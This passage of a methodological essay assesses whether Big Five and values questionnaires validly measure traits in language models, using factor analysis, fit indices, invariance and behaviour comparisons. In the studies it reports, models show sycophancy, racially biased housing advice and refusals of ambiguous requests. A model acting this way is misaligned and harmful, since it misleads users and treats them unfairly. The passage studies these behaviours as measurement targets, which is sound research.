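A model's answers can stay consistent when items are reordered and reworded, but for some reason other than the trait the questionnaire names. The fourth premise of the argument from consistency is that the answers' common cause is the construct the scale measures in people. Nobody can observe a construct directly, but researchers can test a prediction that follows from the theory behind the questionnaire. In people, the 60 items of the BFI-2 fall into five groups, and an item about being talkative correlates much more strongly with the other extraversion items than with items about worry. If the same five traits produce a model's answers, the items should group in the same way for the model.

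### Factors and loadings

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many items by a few unobserved variables, called factors. For one item and one factor,

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

The intercept is the expected answer when the factor is at zero, and the loading is how much the expected answer rises when the factor rises by one unit. If the answers and the factor are both scaled to a variance of 1, the loading is the correlation between them, and its square is the share of the item's variance that the factor explains. In a human sample that Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) cite in *Position*, the BFI-2 item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" has a loading of 0.60 on openness, so openness explains 36% of the variance in people's answers. The item's loadings on the other four traits are between −0.03 and 0.22.

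Loadings also predict how strongly items correlate with one another. Two extraversion items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the second item measures a different trait that correlates 0.2 with extraversion, the prediction drops to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.11. Twelve items on one factor have 12 loadings but 66 correlations, so the data can easily contradict the theory.

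In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher lets every item load on every factor and inspects the resulting pattern. For the Big Five, the loadings should form five blocks, in which each item loads strongly on its own trait and close to zero on the others. Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items should have loadings of opposite sign. Some studies use principal component analysis, a simpler related method, for the same purpose. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which loadings are zero, and the software estimates the others to reproduce the observed correlations as closely as possible.

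### Fit indices

The software summarises the mismatch between predicted and observed correlations in a chi-square statistic. If the factor model is correct, chi-square should roughly equal the degrees of freedom (df), which is the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the excess with that of a baseline model in which all items are unrelated:

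CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ² of baseline − df of baseline)

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses the excess per degree of freedom and respondent:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

Suppose 401 people answer ten items, and a one-factor model with 35 degrees of freedom has a chi-square of 105. The baseline model has 45 degrees of freedom and a chi-square of 1,445. The CFI is then 1 − 70/1,400 = 0.95, and the RMSEA is √(70 / 14,000) = 0.07. The usual cut-offs are a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06, so the one-factor model meets the CFI cut-off but narrowly misses the RMSEA cut-off.

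A factor model can have a good RMSEA even when its items are weak, because it can't be very wrong about correlations that are all close to zero. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer the BFI using 1,000 demographic descriptions of real people. The RMSEA was 0.06, the same as in the human data, although most of the loadings were below 0.50. Researchers therefore need to check the loadings as well as the fit.

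### Levels of measurement invariance

Even if five factors fit both people and AI models, comparing their scores requires measurement invariance. This means that respondents with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test for it in steps, each of which constrains more of the factor model's parameters to be equal across the groups.

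| Level | What is equal in both groups | What researchers may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | Speak of the same dimensions in both groups |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Compare how the factor relates to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Compare average levels of the factor |

The last level matters most for headlines that compare models with people. In the study by Sakai and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.61 points above the human average on agreeableness. If training had raised the intercepts of the agreeableness items by 0.61 on average, GPT-5 would get that score with the same level of the trait as the average person.

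At each step, researchers check how much the fit worsens. A common rule, which *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) applies to a questionnaire about people's AI use, allows the CFI to fall by at most 0.010 and the RMSEA to rise by at most 0.015. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) reports a largely successful test between English and Chinese versions of one questionnaire. The CFI was 0.974 with the same pattern of loadings, 0.971 with equal loadings and 0.964 with equal intercepts. The RMSEA started a little too high, at 0.082, but hardly changed. Translators run such tests on two groups of humans who read the same questions in different languages, and the difference between humans and language models is presumably larger.

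### One hundred personas on the BFI-2

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) brought these methods to wide attention in this field. It covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers compared the models with about a million people on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They reverse-scored the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted each respondent's average on those items from their average on the forward-keyed items. A respondent who answers by content scores about zero, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, which is very rare in people. This measure is twice the constant bias estimated from F and R.

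For the main experiment, each model answered the BFI-2 as 100 characters, each described in short statements such as "I love to hike". The researchers did this once with every item in a fresh context and once with the earlier answers visible. In a third setting, they dropped the characters and fixed the model's first answer at one of the five options, so the 100 runs had only five different starting points. With neither characters nor fixed answers, the models' answers varied too little to analyse.

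None of the three models showed the five blocks in any setting. GPT-4 came closest. A few of its items grouped as they do in people, and there was some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Llama 2's answers formed two components when its first answer was fixed.

The researchers then fitted confirmatory models. The table gives the results for characters with earlier answers visible. Every column except the last shows averages over the five traits, and the human figure in the last column comes from the 50-item questionnaire.

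| | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | RMSEA, one factor per trait | CFI, three sub-scales per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Llama 2's answers have a higher alpha than people's, yet a single factor fits them very badly. This can happen because alpha depends on the average correlation between items, whereas the CFI depends on each correlation separately. Suppose the 12 items of a scale form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.9 within a group and 0.3 between groups. The average correlation is 0.57 and alpha is 0.94. A single factor with equal loadings would predict a correlation of 0.57 for every pair of items, which is wrong for all 66 pairs.

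People's answers miss the cut-offs too. With one factor per trait, the human CFI and RMSEA are almost the same as GPT-4's. The human CFI reaches 0.90 only when the factor model divides each trait into three sub-scales, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, and it reaches about the acceptable level only with a further factor for the general tendency to agree. For the language models, the software found no solution with that factor included. Strictly applying the 0.95 rule to the model with one factor per trait would mean rejecting the BFI-2 for humans, so poor fit in a language model means little unless it is compared with the human fit.

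However, the sub-scale column exaggerates the contrast. For the language models, the researchers required the three sub-scales of a trait to be uncorrelated. Human data couldn't fit such a model either, because an alpha of 0.87 from 12 items implies an average correlation of about 0.36. If items from different sub-scales were uncorrelated, the 18 pairs within sub-scales would need an average correlation of about 1.3, which is impossible. The human figure of 0.90 comes from the developers of the BFI-2, who must have allowed the sub-scales to correlate. GPT-4's fall from 0.78 to 0.55 therefore comes mostly from the restriction. The missing blocks and the poor fit of all five traits together are better evidence that the human structure did not carry over.

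The study did not formally test invariance. Comparing loadings or intercepts between groups makes sense only if the factor model fits each group reasonably well on its own, and it did not fit any of the language models.

### Repeated runs as respondents

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave 365 British people and three GPT models the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality dimensions, and a 42-item questionnaire about dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. Each model completed both 401 times without being assigned a character, at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1.

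GPT-4 Turbo gave some items the same answer every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait items shared too little variance to contain any factor. On the HEXACO-60, the human data fitted the six-factor model only moderately (CFI 0.75, RMSEA 0.07). The analysis of GPT-3.5 produced correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible, and the analysis of GPT-4 never reached a solution. In the exploratory analysis, the items in the human data mostly grouped as the theory predicts. The largest factor in both GPT models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so the models probably varied most from run to run in how they responded to the direction of an item's wording.

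Peereboom and colleagues also report correlations between honesty-humility and the dark traits. In people, these are negative, at −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's were also negative, at −0.22 to −0.24, and a researcher who had not run a factor analysis could have reported this as evidence of validity. GPT-3.5's were all positive, at about 0.41.

But factors computed across repeated runs of one model, like alpha computed the same way, describe only how that model's answers vary. Peereboom and colleagues assumed that a model is like a population and that each run draws a respondent from it, though they acknowledge that this may be wrong. They also found no sensible structure when they repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures, but this only added more runs of the same models.

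The worked example in *Position* has the same limitation. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the BFI-2 100 times at temperature 1 and found that the item about being inventive had a loading of only 0.25 on openness. The trait explained 6% of the item's variance, compared with 36% in people, and they conclude that the item can't measure GPT-4's personality. Eighteen of the 60 items never varied, which left 42. Extracting five components from 100 rows and 42 columns of random numbers gives loadings with a typical size of about 0.23, so GPT-4's answers look like random variation around a fixed profile. That is a good reason not to treat repeated runs as a population, but it doesn't show how the item would behave across different models.

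### Different models as respondents

*Personality Without Persons?*, by Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), is the largest study that treats each model as one respondent, covering 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories make sense for a language model and used the inventory that did best, so the results are unlikely to be due to items about things models lack. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more. Instruction tuning had moved scores towards the socially approved end, compared with the base models. If some models have had more of this training than others, or responded to it more strongly, the approved traits will rise together across models and look like a single trait.

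*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* extends the question from one inventory to 45, on subjects from mindfulness to need for closure. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one summary score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores for each of 50 models. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models and the second for 12.0%. In random data of this size, the first component would account for about 8%. Scores from questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and general personality all had correlations with the first component above 0.90 in absolute value.

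Models at one end of the component were more likely to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less likely to endorse flattering ones. Three psychology students who had not seen the models' answers rated 300 items. Their ratings of inner-life content and social desirability each independently predicted an item's correlation with the component, and desirability was the stronger predictor. Models also differed less on many items about experience when the prompt asked for the answers of a typical human. Much of the difference between models' profiles may therefore reflect how readily each describes itself as having experiences at all. However, six rated properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in the items' correlations with the component, so this interpretation leaves much unexplained.

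The 47.1% is a share of the variance in the 45 summary scores, not in the answers themselves. Each score weights a questionnaire's items by the largest factor within that questionnaire. For a questionnaire that measures several traits, the score keeps whatever separates the models most and discards the rest. The BFI-2 might still contain weaker dimensions that resemble the human ones, but this analysis was not designed to find them.

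Models can also have a factor structure that differs from the human one. Contreras wrote 240 rating-scale items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests, and found five factors among his 25 models. He calls them responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. No correlation between these factors and the Big Five remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Alphas were at least 0.93, but the CFI was 0.528, so high internal consistency again occurred alongside poor fit.

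Contreras relies instead on Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is the cosine between two columns of loadings. A value of 1 means that the columns are proportional, and two factors conventionally count as the same at 0.95 or above. He compared the first 15 runs of each model with the last 15 and got at least 0.957 for every factor. But both halves come from the same 25 models, whose scores were already known to hardly change between runs. A better test was to leave out each developer's models in turn. Congruence stayed high for most factors, but for verbosity it fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. With so few models and so many items, other samples of models might produce different factors.

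### The circle of values

Values questionnaires can be tested against a more detailed structure than Big Five questionnaires can. Schwartz's theory places ten values on a circle according to whether pursuing one helps or hinders pursuing another. People who care about achievement often care about power, which is next to it, and care less about universalism, which is on the far side. Correlations between values should therefore fall steadily with distance around the circle. If a model's scores don't show this pattern, the researcher can still describe its ratings of individual values, but has no evidence that the values support and oppose one another as they do in people. Claims such as "the model trades power for benevolence" depend on that opposition.

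The standard scoring makes the circle look more present than it is. Once researchers have subtracted each respondent's average rating, the ten centred scores add up to zero for every respondent, so their sum has no variance. If every score has variance V and the average covariance between two scores is C, then

10V + 90C = 0

and the average correlation, C / V, is −1/9, or about −0.11. Some values must appear to conflict, whatever the respondents are like.

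The next table compares two hypothetical groups. In one, the ten values are uncorrelated before centring. In the other, they are evenly spaced around a circle, and the correlation between any two is the cosine of the angle between them.

| Steps apart on the circle | Unrelated values, after centring | Perfect circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | −0.11 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.11 | −0.31 |
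| 4 | −0.11 | −0.81 |
| 5 (opposites) | −0.11 | −1.00 |
| Average of all pairs | −0.11 | −0.11 |

The average correlation is the same in both groups, so counting negative correlations doesn't test the theory. A correlation of −0.11 between power and universalism isn't evidence that they conflict. A correlation of zero between two neighbouring values is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because it is still higher than centring alone would produce. Only a decline in correlation with distance around the circle distinguishes the circular structure from an effect of centring, and the four chatbots that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues tested did not show this decline consistently.

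Lin reports that values questionnaires often give theoretically inconsistent correlations in language models, whereas a method that scores values from free-form text largely reproduced the circle found in humans. He infers that some structural failures may reflect an unsuitable method rather than a missing construct. This is a fair warning, but any software that recognises achievement and power in a text has learned from human writing that the two go together, so the scoring method may itself produce part of the circle.

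### Why a human structure may fail to appear

Poor fit has several possible causes besides the absence of a trait, including a small sample. The BFI-2 experiment used 100 characters, which is few for a factor model of 60 items. By Bartlett's correction, a standard adjustment for small samples, chi-square would come out about a third too high here even if the five-factor model were exactly right. This partly explains the low CFIs for all five traits together, but not Llama 2's RMSEA of 0.65 for a single trait, which corresponds to a chi-square of about 2,300 where 54 would be expected.

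Samples of models also contain fewer independent cases than models. Sühr and colleagues point out that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few pre-trained ones. If models in the same family answer alike, a sample of 244 models from 49 families may provide little more information than 49 independent models.

The choice of characters also affects the fit. Besides the demographic descriptions, Petrov and colleagues used 150 short descriptions of interests and habits, similar to those in the BFI-2 experiment. The table below compares the fit of the BFI's five factors. The IFI is an index similar to the CFI.

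| Respondents | IFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, interests and habits | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, interests and habits | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5, demographics | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, demographics | No solution | No solution |

When the descriptions gave interests and habits, GPT-4's loadings were about as high as people's on four traits but mostly below 0.40 on neuroticism. When they gave demographics, the analysis failed, probably because GPT-4's five factors correlated so strongly. Age, income and marital status are only weakly related to personality, so these descriptions gave GPT-4 little basis for inferring five separate traits. It is unclear how any respondent could have done much better. The result is bad news for anyone who wants to simulate survey participants from census data, but the descriptions themselves lacked the five-factor structure.

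A narrow range of trait levels lowers loadings too. The item about being inventive has a loading of 0.60 in people. If a group of respondents had only 12% as much variance in openness but otherwise answered exactly as people do, the trait would contribute 0.36 × 0.12 = 0.043 to the item's variance, and everything else would still contribute 0.64. The loading would fall to √(0.043 / 0.683) = 0.25, the figure for GPT-4. A one-unit difference in openness would still change the answer by as much as it does in people, so metric invariance would hold. Comparing standardised loadings can't detect this, so researchers who want to test invariance have to compare unstandardised ones.

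Small samples and narrow ranges can't explain everything, however. Random error pulls correlations towards zero, so it would not make four supposedly separate traits correlate at 0.92. Something must have made the four vary together across the 244 models. The models may also differ in agreeableness or openness, but any such differences are small compared with the variation the traits share. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the scores don't measure a construct equivalent to human personality, which seems right for comparisons between models. An earlier paper, *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), compared models' test answers with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them.

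### Why a human structure may appear

Some language-model data, such as the persona data that Serapio-García and colleagues collected from Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, resemble the human structure. This may be because the models represent the five traits, or because the questionnaire items for each trait have similar meanings and a model that understands language will respond to similar statements similarly.

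Researchers could use word embeddings to sort many questionnaire items into sensible groups without asking anyone to answer them. An embedding turns a word or text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Is talkative" and "is outgoing, sociable" would have similar lists, while the list for "worries a lot" would differ more. If a model's answers form the same groups as the embeddings, the structure may come from the questionnaire's language rather than from the respondent.

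How much of a given structure comes from wording is an empirical question. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* used embeddings of 1,324 items to predict how strongly each item correlated with the main component. The predictions correlated at only 0.26 with the actual values, even in the data used to fit them, so they explained about 7% of the variance. This suggests that the main difference between models doesn't come only from similarities in what the items are about, although averaged word embeddings are a crude measure of meaning and miss negation, for instance. The same test would be more informative for the five-factor structure in persona data, where similar wording has a more obvious effect.

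Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, trained language models to reproduce the human factor structure. They took the answers of 15,775 people to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and computed five factor scores for each person. They then added a small trainable component to two open models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3 8B. The component takes a person's five scores as input and was trained to make the model answer 30 of the items as that person did. To create new respondents, they drew sets of five scores with the same averages and correlations as in the human data.

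On the 20 items left out of this training, the factors had an average congruence of about 0.85 with the human ones, roughly double what persona prompts achieved. On the BFI-2, which has different items, the average was about 0.80, slightly below the usual threshold for fair similarity. The correlations between the factors also resembled the human ones, but Milano and Marocco had supplied those correlations themselves. They acknowledge this circularity and give more weight to links with questionnaires on subjects such as grit and procrastination, which were not part of the training.

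The congruence on new items is an achievement for simulating questionnaire data, but it also shows that a human factor structure reveals little about the model that produces it. Qwen2.5 1.5B learned which of its five input numbers matters for which kind of statement, and could extend this to new statements because it understands their wording. This is not the same as acquiring five human traits. The researchers supplied the number of dimensions and the differences between respondents. A persona prompt does something similar in words, with less control over what varies.

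A structure may also depend on how familiar the questionnaire is. Lin notes that models can show stable factors on well-known inventories and lose them when the wording differs from what they saw in training. A researcher who finds five factors should therefore check whether they also appear with newly written items, and whether the answers contain any grouping that the embeddings do not.

### From many models to one

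Suppose a future study tests 500 unrelated models and finds five clean factors, with the same loadings and intercepts as in people. Researchers could then compare levels of agreeableness among the models and between models and people. But they still wouldn't know whether agreeableness is a single thing inside any of the models.

A factor found across models can reflect how companies train them. If companies that train their models to be cautious also tended to train them to be brief, items about caution and brevity would correlate across models and form a factor. But if one company then made its model more cautious, the model's answers about brevity might not change, because the two habits had separate causes.

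Peereboom and colleagues remark that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. This is true of the usual methods, which need many respondents, but Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can experiment on a language model in ways they can't on a person, by changing its parameters, training data or context and observing how its answers change. A suitable experiment would train a model on a few forms of agreeable conduct, such as forgiving insults, and then test whether its answers about trust and helpfulness also shift while its answers about punctuality don't. If this happened repeatedly, and with questions whose wording doesn't reveal the trait being measured, it would be evidence of a common cause within that model. Factor analyses of runs, characters or whole populations of models can't provide such evidence.

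## Whether scores predict what models do

People who score high on agreeableness are, on average, somewhat more cooperative and forgiving than people who score low. The fifth premise of the argument from consistency is that a model's score has the same kind of connection with its conduct. Some researchers test this by comparing the score with the model's answers to another questionnaire, and others by comparing it with what the model does when nobody asks it to describe itself. Researchers often call both comparisons evidence of validity, but a score can agree closely with another questionnaire and still fail to predict behaviour.

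### How two questionnaires can agree without a shared trait

Campbell and Fiske explained in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) that every score reflects both a trait and a method of measurement, so two scores can correlate because they share either one. To separate these influences, a researcher measures several traits by several methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

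Suppose agreeableness and conscientiousness are unrelated, and each is measured by its own questionnaire and its own behavioural test. On each questionnaire, the trait accounts for 10% of the variance in scores, a habit of favourable self-description for 60%, and noise for the remaining 30%. On each behavioural test, the trait also accounts for 10% of the variance, but favourable self-description accounts for none.

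| Measures compared | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness on both questionnaires | Trait and method | 0.70 |
| Agreeableness on one questionnaire, conscientiousness on the other | Method | 0.60 |
| Agreeableness on a questionnaire and in behaviour | Trait | 0.10 |
| Agreeableness on a questionnaire, conscientiousness in behaviour | Nothing | 0.00 |

A paper that reported only the 0.70 would seem to have a strong case, although the score hardly predicts behaviour at all.

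Serapio-García and colleagues found convergent correlations of up to 0.90. These are of the same kind as the 0.70, because the IPIP-NEO and the BFI both use ratings of short self-descriptions. Campbell and Fiske would have placed such figures closer to reliability, which they understood as agreement between very similar methods. Serapio-García and colleagues also require same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait ones. This guards against a habit that raises all the scores together, but not against a method effect that is specific to each trait. A model given a persona that includes "I'm usually very shy" will lower its extraversion ratings on both questionnaires and leave its conscientiousness ratings unchanged, so reading comprehension is enough to pass the test.

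### Knowledge of how traits go together

Even correlations between scales for different attributes may not show that a model has real traits. A model's conscientiousness score could rise and fall with its score for valuing achievement, as happens in people, simply because the model has learned that conscientious people tend to value achievement.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) tested the extent of such knowledge. The researchers used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires, with 16 subscales in total, on subjects such as empathy, loneliness, life satisfaction and the Big Five. For each student and each questionnaire, they put the student's answers into the prompt and had a model complete the other six questionnaires as that student. They did this with 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which had 0.5 to 14 billion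 parameters.

The larger models reproduced the pattern of human correlations between subscales but exaggerated it. The researchers fitted a line relating the models' correlations to the human ones, where a slope of 1 means the two are equally strong. The slope was 0.52 for the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model and 1.53 for the largest. Measurement error weakens human correlations, but correcting for this still left slopes between 1.19 and 1.39 for the models with at least 7 billion parameters.

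The design produces some exaggeration. A student's loneliness depends on many things that a life-satisfaction questionnaire doesn't cover, such as having just moved to a new city. The model can base its guesses only on the answers in the prompt, so they lack the variation that lowers the correlation in humans. Correcting for measurement error doesn't restore that variation, because the variation isn't error.

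Even so, the models produced the expected relations between scales without having seen the students' answers to the other questionnaires. These relations came from knowledge about people, which could also produce the same relations across invented personas. A correlation stronger than the human one is therefore a reason for suspicion.

Hsu and colleagues also compared each model's internal activity when the prompt contained the highest and the lowest possible answers on a subscale, which gave one direction of change per subscale. In Qwen 14B Instruct, the similarities between these directions correlated at 0.66 with the human correlations between the subscales, while no base model exceeded 0.14. Controlling for similar item wording barely changed the results, so the larger instruction-tuned models seem to represent more than which items sound alike. But a model can represent how people differ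 without having those dispositions itself, just as a psychologist can understand neuroticism without being neurotic. The researchers also didn't establish that the models use these directions to answer. Qwen 14B Base exaggerated the human correlations too, with a slope of 1.28, although its directions hardly matched them.

### Personality scores and behavioural tasks

The best-known comparison with behaviour is by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation. They also adapted tasks from psychology to obtain five behavioural scores:

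- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game.
- Stereotyping: the model pairs words for two social groups with positive and negative words.
- Overconfidence: the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, which the researchers compare with its accuracy.
- Inconsistency: the model states its confidence again when it reviews the answer.
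- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion.

For each combination of trait and task, the researchers checked whether the link between them had the direction expected from studies of people. Agreement ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, compared with 50% expected by chance. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and only 52% of those had the expected direction. Agreement was higher for larger models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

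These percentages are weaker evidence against the questionnaires than they look, because the researchers analysed each model separately. They ran each model 27 times, three times for each combination of three short system prompts and three temperatures. They then tested whether a model was more sycophantic in the runs where it had rated itself as more agreeable. Apart from the effects of prompt and temperature, most of the variation between these runs is sampling chance, which can't carry over from one conversation to another. A model with a strong and perfectly steady disposition would also score near 50%.

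Testing whether more agreeable models are more sycophantic requires comparing different models. The pooled analyses come closer to doing this, but their results conflict. Higher agreeableness was associated with less sycophancy among the six small models (a coefficient of −10.46) and with more among the six large ones (6.61). Both results are nominally significant at the 1% level, but the analyses count each model 27 times, which overstates the evidence just as pooling forty runs of four chatbots does.

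The persona experiment in the same study is more convincing. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, then tested how well various scores predicted whether a model had received this instruction. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by at least 37. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.4 in the largest of three estimates and by close to 1 in the others. Similarly, a persona high in self-regulation raised the self-regulation score but had no significant effect on risk-taking. An instruction can therefore greatly change questionnaire answers while barely changing a supposedly related behaviour.

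However, the behaviour may not be closely related to the trait. To link agreeableness to sycophancy, the paper cites a study of agreeableness and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. An agreeable person might well disagree politely without giving way.

### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues chose tests and tasks with a more obvious connection. They compared 16 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and moral values with three tasks that resemble ordinary use:

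- The models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words.
- White and Black users moving to one of ten American cities asked which neighbourhoods to live in. The racism score was the difference in the average prosperity of the neighbourhoods that a model recommended.
- The models gave advice on between 37 and 60 dilemmas for each of five moral values, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured that value. Its judgments matched those of two researchers in 88% of a sample.

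Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicts. Sexism correlated at 0.53 with racism, benevolent sexism (a flattering view of women as pure and in need of protection) correlated at 0.43 with respect for authority, and hostile sexism correlated at −0.28 with concern for fairness. But the correlations between scores and behaviour were moderately to strongly negative for sexism and racism, and weakly positive or negative for the moral values.

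Across the 16 models, the published letter and housing scores have a rank correlation of about 0.10. This comparison follows the spirit of Campbell and Fiske. If general prejudice explained the 0.53 correlation between the questionnaires, it should also link the two behaviours. With 16 models the uncertainty is large, but the questionnaires' shared method explains this pattern better than a shared trait does.

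Model size probably explains the negative correlation for racism. Within a family, larger models tended to show more bias in their housing advice and less on the questionnaire. From the smallest to the largest model, the housing score rose from 0.01 to 2.37 for Gemma 3 and from 0.86 to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5. A model has to know which parts of Chicago are prosperous before it can steer white users towards them. Larger models know more about cities and presumably also more about which opinions people condemn, so size could push the two scores in opposite directions. Even so, a company that used the questionnaire to choose the least biased model would tend to choose one of those with the most biased housing advice.

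### Values in everyday choices

*Knowing But Not Doing* compared ten models' answers to the PVQ-40 with their choices in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. Two language models wrote a possible action for each of Schwartz's ten values, and each question offered four of these actions. Forty-seven Americans completed the questionnaire and a sample of about 110 questions. Across the ten values, questionnaire scores and choice frequencies correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

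Unlike the correlations above, this one measures whether the values that models rate highest are also the ones they choose most often. It doesn't measure whether a model with a higher benevolence score makes more benevolent choices than other models do. With only ten values, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, and averaging over ten models hardly narrows it because their profiles are so alike. The interval is too wide for the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 to be meaningful.

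The study could hardly test whether questionnaires predict differences between models, because the models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. Their average choices also correlated at 0.99 with those of the people in the study, which suggests that the appeal of the options mattered more than the chooser's values. In one example, a separated mother objects to her son meeting his father's new partner. The options include proposing a meeting about their earlier agreement and insisting on her rights as a parent. Most advisers would prefer proposing the meeting, however much or little they value power.

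### A questionnaire written for models

All these studies used questionnaires written for people, so a poor match with behaviour could simply mean that human traits are the wrong categories for models. Contreras removed that explanation by testing a questionnaire he wrote about what models do, with items that use phrases like "I tend to" instead of "I feel". Its reliability is excellent by the usual standards, with alphas from 0.930 to 0.974 for its five factors and nearly identical scores from run to run.

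To measure behaviour, he wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each factor, that invited the behaviour without requiring it. Each model answered each request five times, which gave 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these responses for all five attributes, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated every response except those from its own developer's models.

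| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched neither group's ratings. The average correlation between the self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't explain this low correlation, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor.

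The mismatch between self-reports and people's ratings is most striking for guardedness, because people rated that trait most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below the average for the models, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was far below average, but people rated it slightly above.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Models' self-reports correlated at 0.40 with how wordy people found them, which is 71% of the highest value that the reliability of the ratings allows, although the interval around 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The self-reports correlated more weakly with how many words the models wrote (r = 0.12). The factor includes items about disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, so it may measure unrequested additions more than length.

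Besides its 240 rating items, Contreras's questionnaire has 60 items that each describe a situation and offer four possible reactions. Rating items and situation items about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. All the high alphas come from items in a single format, so they may largely reflect how each model responds to that format.

On responsiveness, the AI judges' ratings matched the self-reports much more closely than people's ratings did (0.53 against 0.18), though both had rated the same kind of responses and agreed with each other at 0.59. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the link between the judges' ratings and the self-reports. One possible reason is that language models have similar representations of how a good assistant sounds, which affect both how they describe themselves and how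 they rate other models. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, a model's self-report and another model's rating of it would then be partly the same method.

But the evidence for this is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is barely significant (p = 0.042), and it appeared on only one of five factors. Contreras also tested whether a single attribute could underlie all three measures. If it did, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings would be at least the product of the other two correlations (0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31). The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the gap could be due to chance. Still, a developer who checked the responsiveness scale only against AI judges would have concluded that it was valid.

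### When the behavioural task is the poor measure

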